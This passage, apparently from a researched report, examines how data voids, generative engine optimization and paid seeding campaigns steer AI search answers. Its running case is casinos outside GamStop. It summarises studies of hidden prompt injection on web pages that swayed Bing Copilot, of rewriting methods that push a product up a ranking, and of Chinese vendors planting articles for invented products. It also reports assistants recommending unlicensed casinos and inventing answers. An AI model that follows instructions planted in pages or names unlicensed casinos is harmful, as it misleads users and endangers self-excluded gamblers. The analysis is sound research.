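The test doesn't show whether one page can do the same when others compete with it. The only evidence on this comes from Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, who read about the trick and published a rival page that put herself first. The assistant still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if other pages had filled the void. A new casino affiliate faces the same kind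 of competition, because hundreds of pages already answer the GamStop question. Those pages also promote unlicensed casinos, so the competition doesn't protect people from gambling harm.

### Kremlin disinformation: gaps or seeding?

Germain deliberately filled a gap in what the web covered. When nobody admits to planting a bad page, it is harder to tell whether an assistant repeated it because someone planted it or because there was nothing better. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tried to separate these explanations for the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in translation. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had reported that assistants repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. It suggested that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding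 the web with falsehoods so that they would end up in training data or in the search results that assistants use.

Alyukov and colleagues put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They used four separate instances of each assistant in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard. Another three asked about broad claims that major media had debunked many times, such as that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five asked about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, for example whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

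Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8 percent), and just four of those used the link to back up the claim. Of the 34, 14 were replies to NewsGuard's questions, 20 to the very specific questions, and none to the broad ones. The researchers argue that this pattern fits data voids better than grooming, because successful grooming would have produced Pravda links across all kinds of question.

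The results suggest that Pravda pages lose when good pages compete with them. They are weaker evidence that nobody placed the pages with assistants in mind, because planted pages would also do best without competition. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but point out that Pravda sites republish pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. A network hunting for voids would presumably concentrate on obscure stories. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research which found that hostile states may be doing that, so both explanations can be true.

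Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, or 13.5 percent of its own 104 answers, yet it never linked to a Pravda site. It may have read Pravda pages without listing them, repeated claims from its training data, or guessed. Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix on methods that they let each assistant decide whether to search the web, so a void in the search results may not explain every answer.

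The study's main pattern probably carries over to commercial spam, so promotional pages should do best on narrow questions that nobody else covers. All seven assistants in the European audit recommended casinos when asked for ones not on GamStop. The study's reassuring conclusion carries over much less well. Alyukov and colleagues think users will rarely run into Pravda material because few people ask about laboratories in Armenia, but people do look for casinos outside GamStop. The regulator's own research identifies such searches as a key reason players end up on illegal sites, as the affiliate site Gambling.com reported in *Gambling Commission* (2026).

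Most of the answers that linked to Pravda also cautioned that the claim was unverified or disputed. A false story about a laboratory can contradict other pages that the assistant retrieves or was trained on. But a casino's claim that it isn't on GamStop is usually true, so a fact-check would find nothing wrong. Pravda sites copy whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whereas affiliates choose a search term and write for it. They fill the commercial void deliberately, even if their aim is to rank on Google.

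### Testing the void explanation

Applied to affiliate spam, the void explanation needs four premises:

1. Few independent pages answer the question as the user worded it.
2. The assistant searches the web and reads the promotional pages that do answer it.
3. It names firms from those pages when it could have declined to name any.
4. The publishers wrote the pages for people who use search engines, and would have written them if assistants didn't exist.

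The first three are enough to explain a promotional answer, and only the fourth conflicts with the idea that publishers are targeting AI systems. Germain's page satisfies the first three but not the fourth.

For the GamStop question, the first premise is well supported. The second is likely but unproven, because the published audits did not trace the recommended casinos to the pages that the assistants read. The third depends on the second, since an assistant could also have learned a casino's name in training. Timing supports the fourth, at least for the older pages. Rightlander was already studying "not on GamStop" marketing in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, so affiliates had enough reason to write these pages without it. A page written after ChatGPT's release can serve both audiences, so its date doesn't show which one it was written for.

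One way to test the explanation is to ask questions that good pages do answer. ChatGPT gave a Greek user ten blacklisted casinos in reply to a question about bonuses and quick payouts. Licensed casinos advertise these too, so a lack of good pages can't easily explain the answer. Something else must have contributed, such as affiliates outranking the licensed firms or the assistant failing to check licences. That still wouldn't show that anyone had targeted assistants, because ordinary SEO could have the same effect.

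Researchers could also publish a good page for a question that lacks one. If the question had only lacked good pages, promotional answers should become rarer and stay rare. Someone working to control the answer would probably respond with more pages or a new phrase. Golebiewski and boyd describe white nationalists moving to a different wording after news coverage used "black on white crime", a phrase that had led searchers to white supremacist sites. Such a response would reveal a persistent opponent, though perhaps one who cares only about Google.

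To show that publishers were targeting AI assistants, investigators would need evidence from the pages or the people behind them. Strong evidence would be a page that shows AI crawlers different text from what human visitors see, or a contract that promises to get a client mentioned in ChatGPT.

### Why filtering is not enough

Filtering out affiliate pages can help when they are crowding out good ones. Results on ashwagandha, for example, would still include the fact sheet. But results for "casinos not on GamStop" may then have no page left to cite that contains a list. Golebiewski and boyd warned in 2018 that removing bad pages from a data void would not work without good ones to replace them, because new bad pages would easily take their place. The Commission's steady count of affiliate pages is consistent with that warning.

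A partial clean-up can make the results worse. In 2022 Simon Vincze of the review site Casino Guru used the site's safety ratings to pressure casinos that appeared on non-GamStop pages. He told Yang he had paused the project because he feared only the more cooperative casinos would leave, and scammers would then dominate the top search results.

An assistant that finds no usable page may also make something up. When Gizmodo repeated the hot-dog question after Germain's story, Google's AI Overview replied that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive eating. ChatGPT listed famous technology reporters as hypothetical champions. Google's answer was better, and an assistant should respond in roughly the same way when the only sources for a recommendation are the people selling the product.

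For the GamStop question, an assistant should decline to name a casino however many pages it finds. It can still explain that casinos outside the scheme have no British licence, and pass on GamStop's advice to use blocking software and the gambling blocks that many banks offer. In Affiverse's *Google urged to update gambling blacklist*, GamStop's chief executive, Fiona Palmer, similarly argues that people who search for information about self-exclusion should see only GamStop and organisations that support problem gamblers.

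Official pages written for the exact phrase would also help, because an assistant could cite them. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with reputable news organisations to fill voids in advance, and that they attach warnings to void queries and pass the warnings on to assistants. But affiliates can get around any remedy tied to a phrase by coining another, such as "casinos without self-exclusion". An assistant that recognises what the user is asking for does not need a new page for each phrase. It will sometimes refuse a journalist or researcher with a good reason to ask, but that seems a minor harm compared with giving the same list to someone who has barred himself from gambling.

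Questions about supplement brands need a different answer, because there are too many brands for health authorities to write about each one, and most people who ask show no sign of being at risk. An assistant could give the official evidence on the ingredient and add that it found only the seller's claims about the brand.

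## How pages are rewritten to be cited by AI search

Germain's hot-dog page had no competition, so he could write it however he liked. Most commercial questions already have many pages competing to answer them, and publishers rewrite theirs in the hope that assistants will cite them instead. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) named this practice generative engine optimization and proposed a way to measure its success. Later experiments have reported results ranging from small losses to a method that moved the last of ten products to first place in 80 percent of trials. Much of that range comes from how the researchers set up their tests, and few of the tests resemble the situation of an affiliate trying to get a new page into ChatGPT's answers.

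### Measuring a page's share of an answer

A search engine lists pages in order, so a publisher can judge success by rank. An assistant writes prose, in which one page may support a long opening sentence and another only a few words at the end. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore count the words in the sentences that cite a page, and give earlier sentences more weight:

V(c) = (1 / W) × Σ |s| × e^(−p(s) / n)

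The sum covers every sentence s that cites page c, where |s| is the number of words in s, p(s) is its position in the answer, n is the number of sentences, and W is the number of words in the answer. Pages cited in the same sentence split its words equally. The researchers then rescale the results to total 100 percent across all the pages cited in an answer.

Suppose an assistant answers the woman in Leeds in three sentences. The first has 24 words and cites the listicle that promotes Marlow Spins, the second has 30 and cites a newspaper, and the third has 26 and cites the Gambling Commission.

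| Page | Position | Words | Weight | Weighted words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listicle | 1 | 24 | 0.717 | 17.2 | 40.8% |
| Newspaper | 2 | 30 | 0.513 | 15.4 | 36.5% |
| Gambling Commission | 3 | 26 | 0.368 | 9.6 | 22.7% |

The listicle has the fewest words but gets the largest share because it comes first. If its sentence came after the other two, its share would fall to 20.2 percent.

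The weights rest on the assumption that people reading an AI answer pay more attention to the first sentence. Aggarwal and colleagues based them on studies of clicks in ordinary search results and did not test the assumption on readers of AI answers. *Algorithmic Trust and Compliance* (2026), a paper on British online gambling brands, nonetheless reports as an empirical observation that early statements have more influence.

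The formula also measures only citation, not the meaning of the sentences, so the listicle still gets 40.8 percent if the first sentence cites it only to warn that Marlow Spins has no British licence.

### The first reported gains

Aggarwal and colleagues took the top five Google results for each question and had GPT-3.5 write an answer from their text, with citations. A language model then rewrote one of the five pages, chosen at random, and the researchers compared the page's share of the answer before and after the rewrite. They tried nine styles of rewriting.

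Without rewriting, the chosen page got 19.3 percent of the answer on average, close to an even share among five pages. Adding quotations raised its share to 27.2 percent, a relative gain of 41 percent. The share rose to 25.2 percent with added statistics, 24.7 percent with smoother prose, and 24.6 percent with added references. Stuffing the page with keywords from the question, an old SEO trick, lowered its share to 17.7 percent.

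The experiment did not require the added material to be true. In one example, the rewriting model added a claim that the use of robots had increased by 70 percent to an article about robots and jobs. An affiliate could just as easily add an invented average payout time to a casino review, and the experiment gives no reason to think an honest figure would work better.

The researchers also rewrote all five pages at once. When they added references to every page, the page Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1 percent in visibility on average, while the top-ranked page lost 30.3 percent. Aggarwal and colleagues hope this will help small businesses compete with large ones, but it would also help a casino affiliate ranked below the Gambling Commission.

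The researchers ran a smaller test on Perplexity to see whether the results held for a commercial assistant. In that test, quotations raised the page's share from 24.1 to 29.1 percent. However, Martinez (2026) points out in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* that the researchers uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them on the web.

### The page has to be found first

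Most later research has the same limit. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), the standard test gives the assistant the same set of pages before and after the rewrite. This isolates the effect of the wording, but it doesn't test whether a search would retrieve the page, which is the step where a new affiliate page is most likely to fail.

Martinez, who reviewed 45 studies of GEO, writes the chance that an answer cites a page as a product of three probabilities:

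P(cited) = P(assistant searches) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given retrieval)

Suppose the assistant searches 80 percent of the time, finds the listicle in 10 percent of those searches, and cites it 30 percent of the time when it finds it. The listicle is then cited in 2.4 percent of answers. If a rewrite raises the citation rate from 30 to 42 percent, that share rises to about 3.4 percent. But if the new wording also cuts the chance of retrieval from 10 to 7 percent, the share falls back to about 2.4 percent. A test that keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed would still show a 40 percent gain.

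Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test by Kim and colleagues (2026) that restored the retrieval and reranking steps and used 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries. Rewriting the main text of pages made them about 9 percent less likely to appear in the first 20 results and 16 percent less likely to be in the top ten after reranking. Their final citation rate fell by 6 percent.

General writing advice also transfers poorly between subjects. In C-SEO Bench (Puerto et al., 2025), only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant gain, and none of the 3 were in question answering. Moving a page higher in the list that the model read had more effect than most rewrites, which suggests that affiliates who are good at ordinary SEO have an advantage with assistants too.

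There is little evidence from real traffic. Martinez reports on one website where visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after the owners optimized some of the pages. Visits to the untouched pages rose 3.5-fold over the same period because more people were using ChatGPT. Martinez calls the difference suggestive, and finds no technique in the 45 studies with a stable effect on whether several assistants find a page in the first place.

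### Automated rewriting

The 2023 experiments used nine styles the researchers devised themselves. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoGEO, a system that works out the style from the assistant's own answers. For each question, it picks the two pages whose shares of the answer differ most and asks a language model to explain the difference. It repeats this for thousands of questions, merges the explanations into a short list of rules, and has a model rewrite pages to follow them.

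AutoGEO raised the visibility measures by 35.99 percent on average without lowering the quality of the answers. The rules differed between assistants and between subjects, and pages gained more when the system rewrote them for a particular assistant. Wu and colleagues also trained a small model to do the rewriting at about 0.7 percent of the cost of the full version. At that price, a publisher could afford to rewrite thousands of listicles and redo them whenever an assistant changed. But the tests gave the assistant five fixed pages per question, so they didn't measure whether a search would find the rewritten pages.

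For *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) collected 13,746 requests for product advice from a Reddit forum, matched each with ten Amazon listings, and asked five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rank the listings. A separate model, instructed to keep to the facts, then rewrote one listing without seeing the shopper's request, as a real seller would have to.

Bagga and colleagues tested 15 commonly recommended writing styles and found that most lowered a listing's rank. A listing rewritten as an advertisement fell 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranking model. This may be partly because the ranking models were instructed to mark down manipulative listings. The researchers then had a model repeatedly revise the 15 rewriting prompts, using the ranking results as feedback. This improved results for 63 of the 75 combinations of prompt and ranking model.

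Those improvements are less impressive than they sound. The largest, of more than four places, came from revising a prompt that had originally told the model to turn the listing into a short story. Averaged over the five ranking models, the best revised prompt moved a product up by only 0.29 places out of ten. GPT-5, given a single sentence asking it to make the listing rank higher, moved a product up by 0.56 places on the same test questions. Using a better model might therefore help a seller more than searching for a better prompt.

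The 80 percent figure comes from a much easier test. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, describe a method called CORE that adds text to the last product in a list of ten. The text might imitate a buyer's review or the reasoning of someone comparing the products. Without the added text, the last product never reached the top five. With the most effective kind of text, it came first in 80.3 percent of trials and reached the top five in 91.4 percent, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

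CORE's review and reasoning versions draft text for a known question and a known list of competitors, check where the product ranks, and revise the text until it ranks high enough. The text can also describe a purchase that never took place, which the factual rewrites in E-GEO could not. A casino affiliate doesn't know exactly what the user will ask or which pages an assistant will fetch alongside its own. Jin and colleagues show that the wording of a single entry can overturn a ranking, but their success rate doesn't reliably indicate what an affiliate could achieve on the open web.

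### The same texts under a different test

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 methods on a common test. It is unrelated to the earlier GEO-bench, a collection of 10,000 questions from Aggarwal and colleagues. The earlier benchmark measures how much of an answer cites a page, while the 2026 one measures how far a product or document moves up a list.

Nimase and colleagues used 729 items as targets and gave every ranking model the same prompt. Because models tend to favour certain positions in a list, they shuffled each list into ten orders and took each target's median rank. They scored the change in rank on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a jump from last place to first.

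Nimase and colleagues also scored texts produced by an existing method, StealthRank, under two evaluation scripts. The texts gained 0.25 on average under StealthRank's own script but 0.05 under the common test. In a list of ten, those gains correspond to moving up two and a quarter places and less than half a place. On one dataset, the gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03. The two scripts differed in how they formatted the prompt, listed the products and worded the question, and only the common test averaged over shuffled lists. Nimase and colleagues did not test these differences one at a time, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

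The strongest method in the common test tried out texts on the ranking model and kept the ones that did best. It gained 0.179 and moved 24 percent of its targets to first place. Rewriting in the six best styles, by a model without access to the ranking model, gained between 0.079 and 0.125. Methods that used the ranking model's internal parameters gained at most 0.031, though they were run without access to the prompt used in the test. A marketer with a chatbot could therefore do better than a specialist with access to the model's parameters.

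These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. On GPT-4o-mini, no method gained more than 0.099. CORE was not among the 15 methods, so this check does not cover its success rate.

### Experiments on Bing Copilot and Perplexity

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested commercial assistants that read live web pages. They put up 50 pages for invented cameras, books and news sites, some with instructions hidden in text that human visitors couldn't read. This technique, called prompt injection, works when a model follows instructions in a web page as if they came from its user or developer.

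In one experiment, Bing Copilot had to choose between invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended the invented cameras 34.0 percent of the time when their pages were clean. When the pages contained a few lines of hidden instructions, the rate rose to 59.4 percent, about as often as it recommended the real cameras (57.9 percent).

Another experiment used pages for two invented cameras. Copilot always recommended both when neither page contained an attack. When one page did, Copilot recommended the camera on that page 2.5 times as often as the other. The attack worked by pushing the rival out of the answer, which ordinary SEO has no straightforward way to do.

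Nestaas and colleagues also studied what happens when the sellers of four competing products can all use the trick. Each seller did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but when they all attacked, assistants recommended each product less often than if none had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks.

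An important weakness of the product experiments is that the prompts told the assistants to look on the researchers' own website, because a normal search would not have found the invented pages. In one test without this restriction, the researchers hid text on their laboratory's GitHub page claiming that GitHub was the only reliable source about their work, and it influenced both Copilot and Perplexity in ordinary searches. That page already ranked near the top for the laboratory's name, so an affiliate's page would still need to rank well before hidden text could help.

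The results are also from early 2024. Microsoft acknowledged the problem at the time and said it was building further protections, so the same text may no longer work on Copilot.

### A thousand real spam pages

Experiments with invented pages provide little evidence about the spam already on the web. Chen and colleagues collected 1,000 black-hat SEO pages that Google had listed among its first 50 results for some search term. They then entered the same search terms three times in each of nine AI search products and checked whether the product cited the spam page.

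The collection contained 200 pages for each of five tricks:

- mixing illicit promotion into copied legitimate text
- redirecting visitors from a trusted site to the promoted one
- cloaking, or showing search engines and people different pages
- stuffing a page with popular search terms
- building networks of junk sites that link to each other

Chen and colleagues report that the products blocked 99.78 percent of these attacks. In 15.7 percent of attacks, the product didn't search the web. When it did search, it didn't fetch the spam page 98.2 percent of the time. When it fetched the page, the model that wrote the answer left it out of the list of sources 85.2 percent of the time. Overall, about two in 1,000 attacks reached that list.

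Citation rates varied by product. ChatGPT cited none of the pages, and Gemini cited only a few that mixed spam with legitimate text. Perplexity and a smaller product called Komo did worst. Multiplying the rates for Komo's three stages gives a citation rate of about 1.6 percent, seven times the average but still low.

ChatGPT stopped 75.8 percent of the attacks by not searching, but in more than two thirds of those cases it had misclassified the search term as a statement rather than detecting spam. The researchers entered keywords, whereas a person looking for a good casino would usually ask a question, so the protection from this error would mostly disappear with real users.

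The retrieval results are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the page was missing from the results, whatever the reason. When they put the products' rewritten search terms into Google, 98.16 percent no longer brought up the spam page, and some products use a different search engine anyway. An honest page from Google's first 50 results might well vanish too, but the paper gives no blocking rate for honest pages. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 98.2 percent blocking rate comes from resistance to spam and how much from different searches returning different pages.

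The models were already old when the paper came out in March 2026. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for ChatGPT and Gemini 1.5 for Gemini, the first version of each product with full search. Newer models may be better at recognising spam, but they may also search more often, so the blocking rate could have risen or fallen.

### Four hundred and fifty test websites

Chen and colleagues then built 450 small websites in nine groups of 50, each promoting a different invented brand of the same kind of product. One group had plain pages, and another used the older technique of mixing promotion into news text. The other seven each tried a technique aimed at AI search, such as shorter paragraphs, extra images, a question-and-answer format, or phrases that the assistant was likely to search for.

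Each percentage is one group's share of a product's citations, not a success rate. If the techniques made no difference, each of the nine groups would get about 11 percent.

| Product | Plain pages | Likely search phrases | Shorter paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Komo | 2.4% | 26.8% | 41.5% |
| Khoj | 15.3% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Storm | 14.0% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| Perplexica | 19.4% | 0% | 51.6% |
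| GPT Researcher | 0% | 24.3% | 59.5% |

Pages with shorter paragraphs did best in four of the six products, but they did worse than plain pages in Storm. Pages containing likely search phrases got about a quarter of the citations from three products and none from Perplexica. A seventh product, Open WebUI, retrieved some of the test pages but cited none of them.

Some of these percentages probably rest on very few citations. All of Perplexity's are multiples of 12.5, as they would be if it had cited only eight pages. Its 37.5 percent for shorter paragraphs would then be three citations, when one would be expected by chance. Shorter paragraphs likely help, given the pattern across products, but Perplexity's result alone would be weak evidence.

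The prompts also told the products to search only the researchers' domain and recommend only what they found there, so the test sites competed only with each other. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open any of the sites, so the experiment did not test how the techniques would work on two of the most widely used assistants.

### Blocked spam and recommended casinos

The 99.78 percent blocking rate isn't directly comparable with the results of the casino audits, because the tests defined failure differently. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the assistant didn't cite one particular page, even if it cited a different spam page on the same subject. In the casino audits, an assistant failed if it named any unlicensed casino, wherever it had found the name. This difference may explain why ChatGPT cited none of the 1,000 spam pages but, by AlienWP's count, recommended unlicensed casinos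 in most of its replies to Investigate Europe.

An assistant could reject each spam page almost every time and still cite spam in most of its answers if there are enough pages. The Gambling Commission's searches keep finding about 480 affiliate pages for illegal casinos. If each had a 0.22 percent chance of being cited in a given answer, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would appear is 1 − 0.9978⁴⁸⁰, or about 65 percent. Real pages are not independent, and the 0.22 percent comes from a different kind of spam, so the 65 percent is not an estimate of how often assistants cite these pages.

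Chen and colleagues' second count is closer to what the audits measured. For search terms related to illegal content, they used a classifier to check whether each source the products cited was an illicit site. On average, 0.92 percent were. The figure was 2 percent for ChatGPT, which had cited none of the 1,000 target pages.

Both counts cover only links, so they leave out any casino an assistant names without citing a page. Blocking pages also doesn't remove names the model learned in training.

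Of the 1,000 pages, 400 used popular search terms unrelated to their content, so an assistant looking for relevant pages had good reason to drop them. A listicle of casinos outside GamStop, by contrast, matches what the user asked for. It can have short paragraphs, recent dates and accurate payout times, and use none of the five tricks. A filter for black-hat SEO could correctly let it through by its own rules, because the problem with the page is that the casinos have no British licence.

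## Evidence of paid campaigns to influence AI answers

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* that an AI answer usually shows the address of a cited page, but not who paid for the page or why they published it. So an investigator usually has to look beyond the answer to find out whether someone aimed the page at AI assistants.

Intent and effect also need separate evidence, because a vendor can promise a client a mention in ChatGPT and fail to deliver it, and ChatGPT can cite a page that nobody created to influence its answers. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

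| Evidence | Intent | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor's offer | Someone sells influence over assistants | None shown |
| Coordinated publishing | Someone organised the promotion, perhaps for search engines | None shown |
| A citation | None shown | The page reached the answer |
| A test purchase for an invented subject | The vendor does this for money | The pages caused the mention, though with little competition |
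| Answers compared with and without a real client's pages | None shown | The pages caused the mention despite competition |

The ideal evidence would be a contract from a real client together with the comparison in the last row, but nobody seems to have published both for the same campaign. The best evidence of the other kinds comes from China.

### What vendors sell

Liu and colleagues looked for GEO vendors between January 2025 and March 2026 and found 13, eight serving the Chinese market and five the English-language market. Advertised entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Between three and six of the Chinese vendors advertised posting content across other people's platforms (the paper's text and table disagree on the number), and none of the English-language vendors did.

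The trade is much bigger than 13 firms. In KrASIA's *GEO or gimmick?*, a marketing director estimates that China has at least 500 providers and perhaps 1,000, many of them former SEO or public relations agencies. Brands were paying for the service during the Double 11 shopping festival in November 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Brands Compete for Visibility in AI Chatbots*. *Position* (2026), a paper on the risks of GEO, cites a $40 million funding round that valued the marketing company AirOps at $225 million.

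The way vendors test their work is the clearest evidence that they intend to change AI answers. Wang Dingtao, an official of a Beijing industry association, describes a typical job in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026). The client chooses which assistants to target, and the vendor works out the search terms, writes the content and places it. The vendor asks the assistants about the product before and after placing the content. If the brand was missing from the first answer and appears in the later one, the vendor has made what Wang calls a basic delivery.

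A vendor who publishes articles for a client and then checks whether AI assistants name that client is plainly trying to influence their answers. But this test is a poor measure of success because answers vary from run to run. A vendor who keeps asking may eventually get an answer that names the client even if the articles had no effect.

Wang says many buyers are smaller brands that can't afford advertising on the big platforms. Sellers of health products and cosmetics are especially keen to buy, because their margins are high and their industry standards are immature. The same conditions make supplements attractive to affiliates.

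### Fourteen dollars for thirteen posts

To see what a vendor delivers, Liu and colleagues invented a scientific imaging technique called PedoSAT and checked that ten assistants and three search engines had no information about it. They then posed as researchers who wanted more visibility for a publication. The vendor asked which assistants they wanted to target, which shows that it intended to influence AI answers in this order.

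A vendor received $14 at 18:16 and had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms by 18:44. At 19:44, ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated invented details from it. The accounts used had previously posted about unrelated businesses, so the vendor probably does the same for other clients.

That is about $1.08 a post. The €100 commission on a single player under the casino contract described earlier would pay for more than 100 posts. The price doesn't show whether such posts would work for a casino, though. This was a single order that worked on one assistant, and PedoSAT had no competitors.

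Liu and colleagues also published 27 articles of their own and questioned ten assistants for a week. Eight assistants cited the articles about an invented concept, but only three cited those about an invented product. After one of those three first cited a product article, 36.4 percent of its answers cited one, but only 4.7 percent repeated the planted details.

Those percentages leave out the seven assistants that never cited the product. If the week's 1,004 answers were split evenly among the three subjects (the third was an opinion on a familiar topic), the planted details appeared in 1 to 2 percent of all answers about the product. The articles influenced some answers, but far less than the PedoSAT purchase might suggest.

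### The wristband on television

On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed a similar test on its annual consumer-rights programme. An industry insider working with its reporters used the Liqing GEO Optimization System to promote an invented wristband, the Apollo-9. The wristband supposedly had "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life".

*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two AI models began recommending the wristband within hours after more than a dozen articles were uploaded. *AI Poisoning* (China Media Project, 2026) differs slightly, reporting that one popular chatbot recommended it within hours and several platforms did so three days later. *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (The Star, 2026), published four days after the broadcast, reports that a chatbot had been recommending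 it over the past week.

The question was "Recommend smart health bracelets", according to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI*. The test is more relevant to affiliate marketing than Germain's hot-dog page or PedoSAT, because many real products compete for that recommendation. TechRepublic's *China Probe* notes that the programme did not name the two chatbots. The published accounts also don't give the number of times the insider asked, so the success rate behind the two televised successes is unknown.

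The programme also included claims from a vendor, which said it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. Its founder said that "every business loves it", and that businesses poison AI answers themselves while hoping their rivals won't. Three-month subscriptions for such services cost from 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). These are a salesman's claims about unnamed clients, but he had little reason to lie about the service being aimed at AI assistants.

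ByteDance said that systems like this had not affected Doubao, but Doubao was the assistant that cited the vendor's post in Liu and colleagues' purchase. Alibaba said that similar technologies did not affect the core reasoning of its model, Qwen. That may be true, but a model that reasons well can still recommend the Apollo-9 if it relies on a page full of invented facts.

### From two articles to 1,985 accounts

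Test purchases involve invented products, so they don't show how much of this promotion real firms buy. To look for promotion bought by real firms, Tang and colleagues ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor. The vendor published one on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and the other on the content platform 360kuai.

The researchers collected the other articles on those two accounts and identified the firms those articles promoted. They searched for the firms' names, found more accounts that wrote about the same firms, and repeated the process with the new accounts. They also searched Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform owned by Baidu.

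To count as part of the network, an account had to have published something since the start of 2025 and meet at least one of these conditions:

- it promoted at least two clients
- it used the same or a very similar title as another account promoting the same client
- it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts

The rule matched 3,755 accounts. Tang and colleagues collected the articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets, leaving 1,985 for analysis.

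To check the rule, an annotator read the articles of a sample of Bilibili accounts and reached a definite verdict on 72. The rule and the annotator each assigned 65 of these accounts to the network, and 60 accounts were in both groups, so the rule's precision and recall were both 92.3 percent.

The sample contained only seven ordinary accounts, and the rule wrongly accepted five of them. Accepting all 72 accounts without the rule would have given a precision of 90.3 percent. The check suggests that most accepted accounts publish coordinated promotion, but it provides little evidence that the rule can exclude ordinary accounts.

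An account can count as part of the "network" just by promoting two clients, as most accounts run by any marketing agency would. Tang and colleagues do not identify an operator, so the 1,985 accounts may belong to several businesses that share clients, or to competitors.

The accounts had published about 733,000 articles, and the researchers classified 466,357 of them as placements. About 11 percent of the placements name an identified client in the title. The researchers inferred the rest from the format of the title, a text classifier or the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89 percent of 153 articles, but a third of the placements identified by the classifier had a score below 0.6, so many individual labels are uncertain.

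The crawl also missed accounts. Tang and colleagues estimate that, of the accounts they could have reached by searching for client names, it found about 66 percent on Bilibili, 74 percent on Baijiahao and 90 percent on 360kuai. The total could therefore be too low even if it includes some articles that nobody paid for.

The evidence of coordination is stronger than the evidence about any one account or article. Some pairs of accounts regularly published the same titles on different platforms, typically 32 minutes apart. For 98 of 175 smaller clients on Bilibili, accounts promoted the same client in the same weeks more often than chance would explain. In one campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements for a bicycle brand. Many of these placements ranked manufacturers as "one king and four queens", with the client as king.

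### Who the articles are written for

Coordinated promotion on Bilibili has hardly any human readers, which suggests it may not be meant for them. The median network account there has 9 followers, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets in the study. One account with three followers had published 915 articles for 44 clients. On Baijiahao, however, the median network account has thousands of followers, so the network does not lack an audience everywhere.

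On most of the Bilibili accounts (Tang and colleagues excluded those that mainly publish car makers' press releases), listicles also rose from 16 percent of placements in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. Most of the increase came from accounts that started in 2025. They published half of that year's placements, and 79 percent of theirs were listicles. Among 211 accounts with at least ten placements in both years, the median listicle share rose only from 7 to 10 percent.

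The timing and format of these placements make AI assistants a likely target, but Chinese search engines may be one too. The pattern fits vendors setting up new accounts to supply assistants with rankings. However, a title such as "Top 10 liver-support tablets 2026" also suits a search engine, and the accounts were already publishing listicles in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Only 0.9 percent of the network's placements in 2026 mention an AI assistant in the title, about the same share as in its non-promotional filler.

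The network's advertisements for GEO services are better evidence. Since 2025, 264 of its accounts have published 2,628 placements whose titles advertise these services. When Tang and colleagues asked assistants which GEO vendor was good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one vendor that the network promotes. So at least some of the people paying for these articles sell influence over assistants' answers, and they presumably meant their own advertisements to have that effect.

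### What nine assistants cited and named

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants nine buyers' questions, generally three times each, and examined the 1,580 different cited pages they could retrieve. They used three levels of attribution because it is often hard to tell who wrote a page.

| Level | Pages counted | All nine | Baidu's Wenxin | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Written by a network account | 4.5% | 18% | 0% |
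| Extended | Also pages with a title matching a network article for the same client, or a network account in the byline | 7.2% | 22% | 0% |
| Broad | Also any page that names the client | 20% | 38% | 16% |

The strict level misses copies on websites that the researchers didn't crawl, while the broad level includes honest reviews and news reports about the client. The network's real share is probably between the two. Some strict and extended matches were genuine news reports or chance matches of names, and removing them lowers the strict share to 3.9 percent and the extended share to 5.8 percent.

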